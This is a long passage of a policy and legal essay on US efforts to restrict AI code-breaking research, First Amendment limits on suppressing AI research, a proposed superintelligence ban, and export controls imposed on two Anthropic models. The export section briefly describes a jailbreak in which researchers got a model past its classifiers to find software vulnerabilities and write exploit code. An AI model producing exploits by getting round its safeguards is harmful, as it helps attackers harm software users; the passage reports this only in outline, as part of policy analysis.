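The main argument for restriction is that replacing encryption takes time. Organisations have to find every program and device that uses the old methods, then change them without breaking anything. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish this several years from now, but are now aiming for the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Each month in which nobody else learns of the weaknesses gives other organisations more time to do the same. Delay helps less with messages that adversaries have already recorded. No later upgrade can protect those, so delay helps only if their contents stop being sensitive before somebody can read them.

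VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials worried that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. That worry supports pausing the research itself, not just its publication, since unpublished findings can still be stolen. The officials had some reason to doubt that the companies could protect their work, because the companies are responsible for their own security.

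Some industry leaders also think the decision belongs to the government. OpenAI's Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had correctly claimed the right to decide "who sees what when". He was speaking on the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders had warned about secret mathematics. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further on 8 December and suggested reserving some dangerous AI capabilities, including code-breaking, for government institutions and national laboratories.

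Altman's position is about who should decide on a pause. It doesn't imply that a pause is wise, and OpenAI signed a statement arguing against one. In it, the two companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. They added that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". HAWK is a good example. The attack came before anyone relied on the scheme, so its designers lost a candidate but the public was not harmed.

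Restricting code-breaking also takes tools away from defenders. Grubbs points out that engineers need AI models to understand a new attack, find the systems it affects and design replacements. Large companies could probably negotiate access to less restricted models, while start-ups and universities could not. Some of his colleagues say models now refuse ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. As an academic cryptographer, Grubbs has a stake in the matter, but Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found leading companies and independent experts making the same case on national security grounds.

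The loss is greatest for the post-quantum standards. The government wants the whole economy to adopt them quickly, but they are much newer than RSA, so mathematicians have had less time to look for flaws. The best models could do much of this work, yet Anthropic's new rules also forbid its customers to search for attacks on these standards. If the companies' internal pauses cover the same research, the United States is adopting new encryption just as the companies have stopped testing it with the country's most capable code-breaking systems. Requiring clearances would make this worse by reducing the number of people who could check results. Mythos Preview devised its attack on weakened AES in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

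The companies kept specific attacks secret themselves, and the case for doing so is strong. Stopping the search for weaknesses is much harder to justify, because the argument depends on rivals not finding the same ones in the meantime.

### How long a result can be held back

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. But even a one-year monopoly would be valuable to an organisation that needs a year to replace its encryption, so the value of a pause depends largely on how soon rivals would catch up.

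The best evidence that the weaknesses are unlikely to stay secret for long is that Anthropic and OpenAI each found some without the other's help. The companies have not said whether they found the same ones. If they did, two teams made the same discovery within what the companies call "recent months", and a third team with a similar model could probably make it too. If they found different ones, there are more weaknesses to find than previously thought, and an attacker needs only one.

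A secret result also tends to last less time when more laboratories are capable of finding it. Suppose each laboratory with a good enough model has the same chance of finding the result every day and takes six months on average. If three such rivals worked independently, the first would find it after two months on average. The British secret of public-key cryptography lasted about four years, but in the 1970s few people outside government worked on ciphers, and they could not be copied as AI models can.

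One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a company that pauses for two months loses about two thirds of its lead. The true lead could be well over 90 days, because such estimates usually compare publicly available models, while the discoveries came from unreleased ones. VandeHei's account also suggests that turning the companies' progress into a working break would take a lot of compute, and Chinese laboratories have less of it. And Anthropic and OpenAI train similar models in the same city, so the success of both is weaker evidence of what a laboratory in China could do. Still, the lead is unlikely to be several years.

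The government had to warn people, but doing so also shortened the time the secret would last. Nobody would replace working encryption without a reason, and rivals can learn where to look from any reason specific enough to be persuasive. Prince named two families of methods within a day or so of the NSA's notice. By 7 December, in Grubbs's timeline, The New York Times had identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. A rival laboratory now knows that a search there is likely to succeed, which is useful when each attempt takes a great deal of computing.

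A 90-day lead would run out before even Anthropic and OpenAI had finished replacing their encryption, and most organisations will be slower. Secrecy can still shorten the period in which attackers know about the weakness and defenders have not yet acted, if defenders use the time.

### Why three companies are easier to restrain than a profession

The companies seem to have largely kept to the pauses for weeks or months, although no statute clearly required them to. The NSA had not achieved anything similar with academic cryptographers in the 1970s and 1980s, who could ignore its requests and whose careers depended on publishing.

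AI companies, by contrast, run the strongest models on their own servers, so a few executives can stop a line of research by reassigning staff and changing what the models will do. The pause cost the companies little money, since few customers pay for new attacks on encryption. They also had their own reasons to be cautious, because they rely on the same encryption as everybody else and would face lawsuits and much stricter regulation if one of their models helped to empty bank accounts. There were so few companies that the government could meet with them privately, and the talks stayed secret for months.

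A rule for all mathematicians would have none of these advantages. No one has a list of the people who might find a weakness, and many of them live outside the United States. They can work with pen and paper, as Grubbs expects to do again, or with whatever model is available. The government would have to enforce the rule against people who may not know they have found something secret, and some of them would go to court.

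Requests have weaknesses too. Nobody outside the companies can check that they have stopped, and VandeHei could not establish that all of them had. Researchers at the companies that paused are frustrated, according to the Reuters sources, and may move to an employer that the NSA has not approached. Above all, a request works only while the companies that receive it control the models that can do the research. Once a model of similar ability is available to download, people can run it without any company's permission.

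## Could American law stop people from doing or publishing AI research?

If the AI companies had refused the NSA's request in 2026, the government would have had little legal power to compel them. No American statute lets an agency forbid a private researcher to publish a new way of training AI, unless the researcher has applied for a patent on it. Congress could pass one, but the First Amendment bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts would have to decide whether the new statute did that. They would probably let the government restrict what people build and run much more than what they write.

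Mark and Scher say that classifying AI research and licensing AI models are both sound policies, so their doubts about whether classification would survive in court carry some weight.

### What counts as speech

Research papers are the hardest part of AI research to restrict, because American courts treat scientific writing as speech. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to cover AI research at universities because of broad precedent on academic freedom. Courts did not adopt the legal scholar Robert Bork's 1971 argument that the amendment should protect only political speech and leave out science.

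Training algorithms probably count as speech too, because engineers write them in languages such as Python and discuss one another's versions, and universities teach much the same techniques. Model weights probably do not, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and weights instruct a machine rather than a person. Mark and Scher compare a model with a skyscraper, whose architect may be expressing something although the law can still dictate the fire exits. They concede that critics could reject the comparison because a language model, unlike a skyscraper, exists to produce language. A court might also hesitate to deny weights protection because scientists now study them to learn how models work, so releasing them can be a way of sharing research.

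Research inside a company may get weaker protection because a commercial algorithm is company property, but this is one of the less certain parts of the analysis. The Supreme Court's weaker standard for commercial speech mainly concerns advertising, and a scientific paper is not an advertisement just because a company employs its author.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that a person writes with a model as that person's speech, though the model has no rights of its own. A mathematician who publishes a proof that a model found would then have the same protection as one who found it without a model.

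### Bernstein's code

The best-known ruling that code is speech came from a dispute over encryption. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence under the export rules on encryption. He sued in 1995, arguing that the rules left him "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm", present it at conferences or publish it.

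The government argued that encryption code is a working device, even if it also conveys ideas. In 1996, Marilyn Patel, a federal district judge in San Francisco, held that source code is a language like any other and that useful speech is still protected. Later that year she ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on speech because it lacked basic procedural safeguards. The government moved the rules from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and she struck down the new version too.

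In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that officials could refuse a licence on almost any ground, with no deadline for deciding and no court review.

The appeals judges expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version of a program, because Bernstein's case did not involve any. Mark and Scher nevertheless read the ruling as denying protection to object code, and they liken model weights to it. There are good reasons to think that weights are not speech, but the ruling does not establish this.

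The case also does not bind other courts on source code. A district judge's decision never binds other judges. An appeals ruling normally binds every federal court in its region, but the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew its first opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its export rules. The case went back to Patel, who eventually dismissed it, and the Supreme Court never considered the question.

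Other appeals courts have since taken a middle position. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred a magazine from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. Mark and Scher list similar outcomes for nuclear reactor software and for files used to print guns. So the government can often regulate code for its effects even when courts accept that the code is speech.

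### Orders and licences

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that stops speech before publication. Judges distrust it more than punishment after publication, because it keeps the public from ever hearing the speech.

A classic prior restraint is a government order forbidding a particular publication, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop The New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the usual test, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people, and merely invoking national security is not enough. The wording comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in that case, but later judges have relied on it.

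An administrative licensing scheme requires people to get approval before they act, as cinemas once had to before showing a film. Courts allow such schemes if the standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher think a licence for releasing AI models could meet these conditions. If a court decided that the First Amendment does not cover models, the scheme would not have to meet them.

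A licensing rule that targets speech for what it conveys must also pass strict scrutiny, so it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government has sometimes met that standard without proving that harm was imminent. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, although nobody had shown that either of the groups in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that courts might accept limits on models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but they suspect that some judges would find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

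An agency that censored research papers would face the harder test even if it called the censorship a licence. Film boards were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, but a board that screened scientific papers would be blocking protected speech. Good procedure alone would not make that constitutional.

### One paper and one agency

Suppose a privately funded university group finds a way to train a model of a given ability with a tenth of the usual compute. The group plans to post a paper, the code and the weights of a small demonstration model. An agency wants all of it withheld, and Congress has already passed a law that lets the agency seek a court order.

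The agency's best argument is that the damage would be irreparable, because nobody can recall a published method. This one would let every laboratory get ten times as much from its existing chips, including laboratories in countries that the United States is trying to keep short of chips.

The government would have much more trouble showing that the paper would cause the damage directly. Somebody would first have to read it, find the chips and engineers, and train a powerful model, which would then have to escape control or fall into the wrong hands. The government could intervene at any of these points without silencing anyone. It would also struggle to show immediate harm, since a large training run takes months and the method might not work at that scale. The group's lawyers would add that another laboratory may soon find the same method, in which case the order would restrict speech without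 preventing the harm.

The agency could cite the 1979 injunction against the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*. The judge doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He therefore accepted faster progress by others as a serious harm, which is the harm the agency would allege. But the hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known, and Mark and Scher pointed out in 2025 that AI's had not been comparably demonstrated. They found no clear precedent for silencing people over a speculative risk, even an existential one. The injunction also came from a district judge, so it doesn't bind other courts.

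If someone published a working attack on the encryption that banks use, criminals could use it that day, and the damage would be hard to undo. An order against publishing it could also expire once the banks had replaced the vulnerable systems. The government would therefore have a far better chance of suppressing one of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 than of suppressing a better way to train models.

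The agency might have a better chance of blocking the group's code than its paper, because a judge could treat the order as regulating what the code does. But blocking the code would achieve little if the paper were public, since a competent programmer or an AI model could rewrite the code from the description. The weights would probably be the easiest to block, but those of a small demonstration model matter least. Speech law gives the strongest protection to the idea, which is what the agency most wants to withhold.

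Doing the research is easier to restrict than publishing it. Running a computer is conduct, and scientists already need permission to experiment on people or to keep the most dangerous germs. If a law regulates economic activity without restricting a fundamental right, the government only has to show that the law is rationally related to a legitimate aim, a test it nearly always passes. A cap on the compute in a training run would very likely survive. A ban on specific small experiments would be less certain to survive, because researchers would argue that it targeted the ideas under study. Courts would be unlikely to uphold a ban on working out a method on paper. Congress could therefore forbid Americans to test a method that they can still publish and foreigners can still test.

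Enforcement would be difficult even if the agency won every argument. It would have to hear about the paper before the group posted it, and posting takes minutes. It could prosecute the authors afterwards, but a trial could confirm or reveal the secret. Mark and Scher report that, for this reason, officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline.

### What the government can already do

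The ordinary classification system does not apply to the university group. Under the executive order that governs it, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls, or has commissioned. Basic research with no clear relation to national security is also exempt.

NSDD-189, a directive that President Reagan issued in September 1985, also covers research the government pays for. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American technology from open university laboratories, and some wanted to restrict unclassified work. A National Academy of Sciences panel advised against broad restrictions, and Reagan largely agreed. The directive leaves "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding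 agency must classify the research, and it should consider doing so before it awards the money. It may not create a category of sensitive but unclassified science unless a statute provides for one.

NSDD-189 would help the university group if it had a federal grant, because the agency could not simply make toning down the paper a condition of funding. George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001. But it is only a presidential policy, so a president can withdraw it without asking Congress. It also excludes proprietary research, which is most of the work at the leading AI companies.

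Courts also limit the conditions that the government can attach to funding. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a clause in a government contract with Stanford University that required official approval before researchers published preliminary results on an artificial heart. But courts enforce secrecy promises from people who accept access to government secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from his book because he had not submitted it for review, although the government did not claim that it contained classified information. The security clearances in the NSA's draft rules are therefore legally attractive to the government. A researcher who accepts a clearance also accepts lasting limits on publication, which the government can enforce without satisfying the test from the Pentagon Papers case. The government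 would still need authority to require clearances from people who work only with private information.

The government may have a stronger power over models that can produce sensitive information about nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 could already apply to them. Under the born-secret rule, a model that explained how to build a bomb might be communicating secret data, even if the explanation drew only on public sources. If a company runs the model on its own servers and can filter the answers, only the answers might be secret, but the weights themselves might be secret if anyone can download the model and retrieve the information.

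The Act makes it a crime to communicate such data with intent to injure the United States or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to do so. AI companies do not intend to help bomb-makers, but several have warned publicly that their models might. Zhang and Henderson think prosecutors could use such warnings against them, since the judge in *The Progressive* case seemed to infer the publisher's state of mind from the danger of the article. The government can also subpoena a developer and seek an injunction against anyone who "is about to" violate the Act, so it could try to block a release in advance.

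They see a high chance that courts would hold a developer liable. That seems too confident, because their main authority is a preliminary ruling in a case that the government later dropped. A developer that had tested its model and found no usable bomb design would also have a good defence. The threat of a lawsuit might still delay the release of downloadable weights. The Act would not help against the university group, whose training method has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

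### A born-secret law for AI

For anything broader, the government would need authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what unclear statutes mean. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would count as a major question, because private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and they conclude that classifying AI research would also need explicit authority. The government might reply that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security, a view that Justice Brett Kavanaugh endorsed in 2025, but it would still need a statute that gave it the power.

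The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require AI developers to report safety tests. Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think it might support demands for information, but probably not a ban on publishing weights or research. So the official in Horowitz's story was describing a power that Congress had granted over atomic weapons but never over AI.

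The Atomic Energy Act is the obvious model for a new statute, but Congress would find dangerous AI research much harder to define than weapons design. A physicist usually knows whether a calculation concerns bomb design, but faster matrix multiplication is useful for video games and weather forecasts as well as AI. A definition broad enough to cover every useful training method would cover much of computer science. If the law covered only methods that cut the cost of the largest training runs, many researchers could not tell in advance whether it applied to their work.

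An agency would also need to update the definition quickly. Normally, the White House can review a major rule for up to 90 days before the public comments and another 90 days afterwards, and the comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days. That can add up to seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Agencies can skip parts of this process for military matters or in emergencies, and Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator more generally. But courts tolerate advance licensing of speech largely because of its procedural protections, so the more of these Congress removes to speed up the agency, the harder the agency's decisions will be to defend.

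### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would give the government explicit authority over AI systems. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would outlaw any system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition that included systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

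The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

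The bill's most far-reaching part would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, with six listed examples. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them, including inside a company. The first example is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving people and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The sponsors said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason has good grounds for concluding that the bill would outlaw models already in use.

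These prohibitions apply to systems, which makes the bill easier to defend than a secrecy law. The university group could still publish its paper, and the pause would not affect its small experiments, since eight H100s would need about 40 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. But the precursor ban has no compute threshold. If the group used a capable AI agent to run its experiments, it might illegally possess a system that accelerates AI research.

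A court that regarded building and running models as conduct would probably uphold the pause. If it regarded models as protected speech, it might well strike the pause down, because the pause has no fixed end and developers could not apply for permission during it. The charter system would be more likely to survive if the department decided quickly and by clear standards.

The precursor ban is also open to challenge for vagueness. The Constitution requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids, but "could lead to" and "greatly accelerate" let prosecutors decide much of what the ban covers. The problem is more serious because, as Reason notes, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Congress could reduce the vagueness by defining each trait with a published test and a score.

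In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He hoped it might attract Republicans. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the broader bill, which uses the term once and does not define it. A ban on running such a process would regulate conduct and could well survive in court. But Congress would have to decide how much of the work people must still do themselves, since engineers already use AI to write code for the next model and check the results. If Congress also banned the publication of methods for self-improvement, the government would again have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

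## Can export law control who uses an AI model?

Congress has not given any agency general power over AI research, but it has given the Commerce Department broad power over exports. In June 2026 the department used that power to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The order took effect at once, and the department withdrew it before any court decided whether it was lawful.

### From release to recall

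Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted organisations, to help them defend their systems. Fable 5 was for the public, so it had stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking.

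On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). In export law a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered a bank in Paris, an exchange student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

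Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. A jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, led to the order. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

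The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's account, in which a tester had found a few minor flaws that the government already knew about. Anthropic later repeated the test on other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

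Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result. If it is correct, the order did not deprive Chinese intelligence of anything the Amazon researchers had obtained. But officials had to decide within days whether the same method might produce something worse, and they could not determine that by testing what it had produced so far.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Some of the company's developers are Canadians working in Canada. Its lawsuit described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

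The government removed the controls in two steps. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and also allowed Anthropic's own foreign employees to use it. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to find and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

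Legion then dropped its suit. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The case ended before a judge ruled on that question.

### A private letter with worldwide effect

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Usually BIS publishes a list of sensitive items, and companies apply for a licence before sending them to certain countries. The Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the list in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May that it would rescind the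 rule.

BIS could act against Anthropic without the list because it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells that company alone that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, without the months of public notice and comment that a new rule normally requires. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

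That breadth fits badly with the regulation that Lutnick cited. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau require a licence for any item subject to the export regulations if there is "an unacceptable risk" that it will reach military intelligence. The section names the military intelligence services of ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An applicant must describe everything it knows about the military intelligence use, and the bureau starts from a presumption of refusal. Terms that make sense for a shipment to a Russian front company make very little sense for a Canadian who writes software for lawyers, and they gave Anthropic no realistic prospect of licensing its foreign customers one by one.

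The government could argue that a spy can pose as a Canadian, so only a general ban would be safe. That would explain why the order went beyond the ten countries, but not why BIS did not restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

Lutnick also relied on a provision of the 2018 Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The Act also requires a process of consultation and public notice to identify such technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what entitled him to skip it.

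The order could reach foreigners inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. If an American company releases controlled technology to an Indian engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule goes by the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a conversation between two colleagues in the same office can require a licence.

### What a user of a model receives

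Both kinds of export require a transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers sending an item out of the country and "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), technology or code is released when a foreigner inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing.

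A Fable 5 user types a prompt and gets a reply, but doesn't see the model's weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, or the code that runs them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore finds it "a considerable stretch" to call the exchange a release. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code.

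Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS did not then consider cloud computing services to be exports. The bill was still pending in Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The vote is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. But it is awkward for the government, whose order five months later assumed the power that the bill would create.

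The government's best reply would probably be that access to Fable 5 can eventually transfer much of what makes it valuable. Through distillation, a foreign laboratory can train a weaker model on enough of Fable 5's answers to give it some of the same abilities. Anthropic would find this argument hard to dismiss, since it has often accused Chinese laboratories of distillation.

*Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing distillation to recovering source code from machine-readable object code. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the definition of a deemed export covers source code "but not object code". It argues that if handing over a program is not a release just because someone might extract its source code, answering a question should not be a release just because someone might distill the model.

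The comparison is persuasive, but it covers only foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is an ordinary export, so Anthropic would have to argue that no copy of the model leaves its servers when someone in Paris uses it. Distillation is also a poor justification for such a wide order. It takes a very large number of questions, which a company can look for and limit, but the order applied equally to people who asked only one question.

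Rozenshtein suggests a different argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. A reply that explains how to build such software might count as technology, and the user plainly receives the reply. This argument would support controlling dangerous answers, much as the born-secret rule might apply to a model's answers about nuclear weapons. But Lutnick's order named the models, not any kind of answer. To justify a ban on all use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

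Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury Department already bans the supply of some cloud services to Russia, but the sanctions statute bars it from restricting "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify.

The order was therefore probably unlawful as applied to ordinary users, who never receive the model. It had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself.

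### Papers and open weights

Export law has much less control over research that scientists share openly. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once anyone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread, such as by posting it on a public website. When BIS revised the rule, one commenter called this a loophole, and another observed that controlled technology seemed to become uncontrolled as soon as somebody published it. BIS confirmed in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that published technology is not subject to the regulations.

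Unpublished work is similarly exempt if it is fundamental research, the openly shared kind that Reagan's 1985 directive protected. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* does not exempt work whose researchers have accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. It expressly covers mathematics, which BIS added in 2016 on the advice of one of its technical committees. The exemption applies even when an American university works with a Chinese institution on the Entity List, a list of organisations that need special permission to receive American exports.

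Export law would therefore not help an agency that wanted to suppress a university group's cheaper way to train models. The group could discuss it with foreign colleagues while writing the paper, then post the paper, the code and the weights. The agency also could not use this law against a company that released the weights of a large model for anyone to download. The law could cover the same model if the company kept the weights to itself, so a company can avoid the control by publishing them, which is the hardest kind of release to reverse.

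Anthropic could plausibly have argued that Fable 5 was published because anyone could subscribe to it, according to *Harvard Law Review*. The argument has an obvious weakness, because subscribers could use the model but could not copy it or pass it on. But the government would have trouble making that point, because if subscribers never received the model, they did not receive an export either.

BIS has narrowed the exemption for published material before. It still controls some encryption software after publication, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The bureau could try to extend these controls to model weights, which a machine can also use directly, and courts might accept this if they agreed that weights are not speech. It would have to act before a release, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.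 Extending the controls to papers would be much harder, since the government would again be restricting scientific writing.

The research exemption ends when a company decides to keep its results private. Export law can therefore apply to the leading laboratories' unpublished training methods, and BIS could in principle require a licence before a foreign employee learned them. The same is true of the attacks on encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed later in 2026 not to publish, although their mathematicians would have had the exemption's protection at a university.

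### The effects of the order

The government acted three days after the models came out. Anthropic complied with the letter within hours because it runs its models on its own servers and could not risk the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" that Lutnick threatened. The letter's doubtful legal basis made no practical difference in the short time it was in force.

An order aimed at foreign spies also cut off allies and Americans. The British government's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models for dangers. Companies that had built the models into their products had to find replacements. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised these companies to work out which of their employees were foreign and whether any software passed those employees' requests to a controlled model. If such orders became common,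 firms would have to check employees' nationality before giving them ordinary office tools. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. This dependence gives their governments a reason to support other suppliers.

The order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models whose safeguards the government wanted the company to repair, an effect that deserves more attention than it got. Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos 5 controls on 26 June, but in his letter he did not mention Fable 5, the model with the disputed safeguards. Rozenshtein warns that lasting controls of this kind would make it very difficult for American laboratories to recruit the foreign researchers they rely on. That would weaken the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

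A private letter also makes it hard to tell a security measure from a punishment. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In August a judge found the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That ruling did not concern the export order and doesn't prove that the Commerce Department shared the Pentagon's motives. But Lutnick published neither his evidence nor the standard he applied, so outsiders could not rule out a shared motive.

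The government gained influence that outlasted the order. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them. OpenAI gave its next model first to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government, although it had received no publicly known order like Anthropic's. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Lutnick, in his letter of 26 June, also kept the right to change the licence requirements again. Anthropic already knew how quickly the government could take its best model off the market when, in October, it reportedly paused its code-breaking research at the NSA's request.

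## Would controlling AI chips be enough to stop research?

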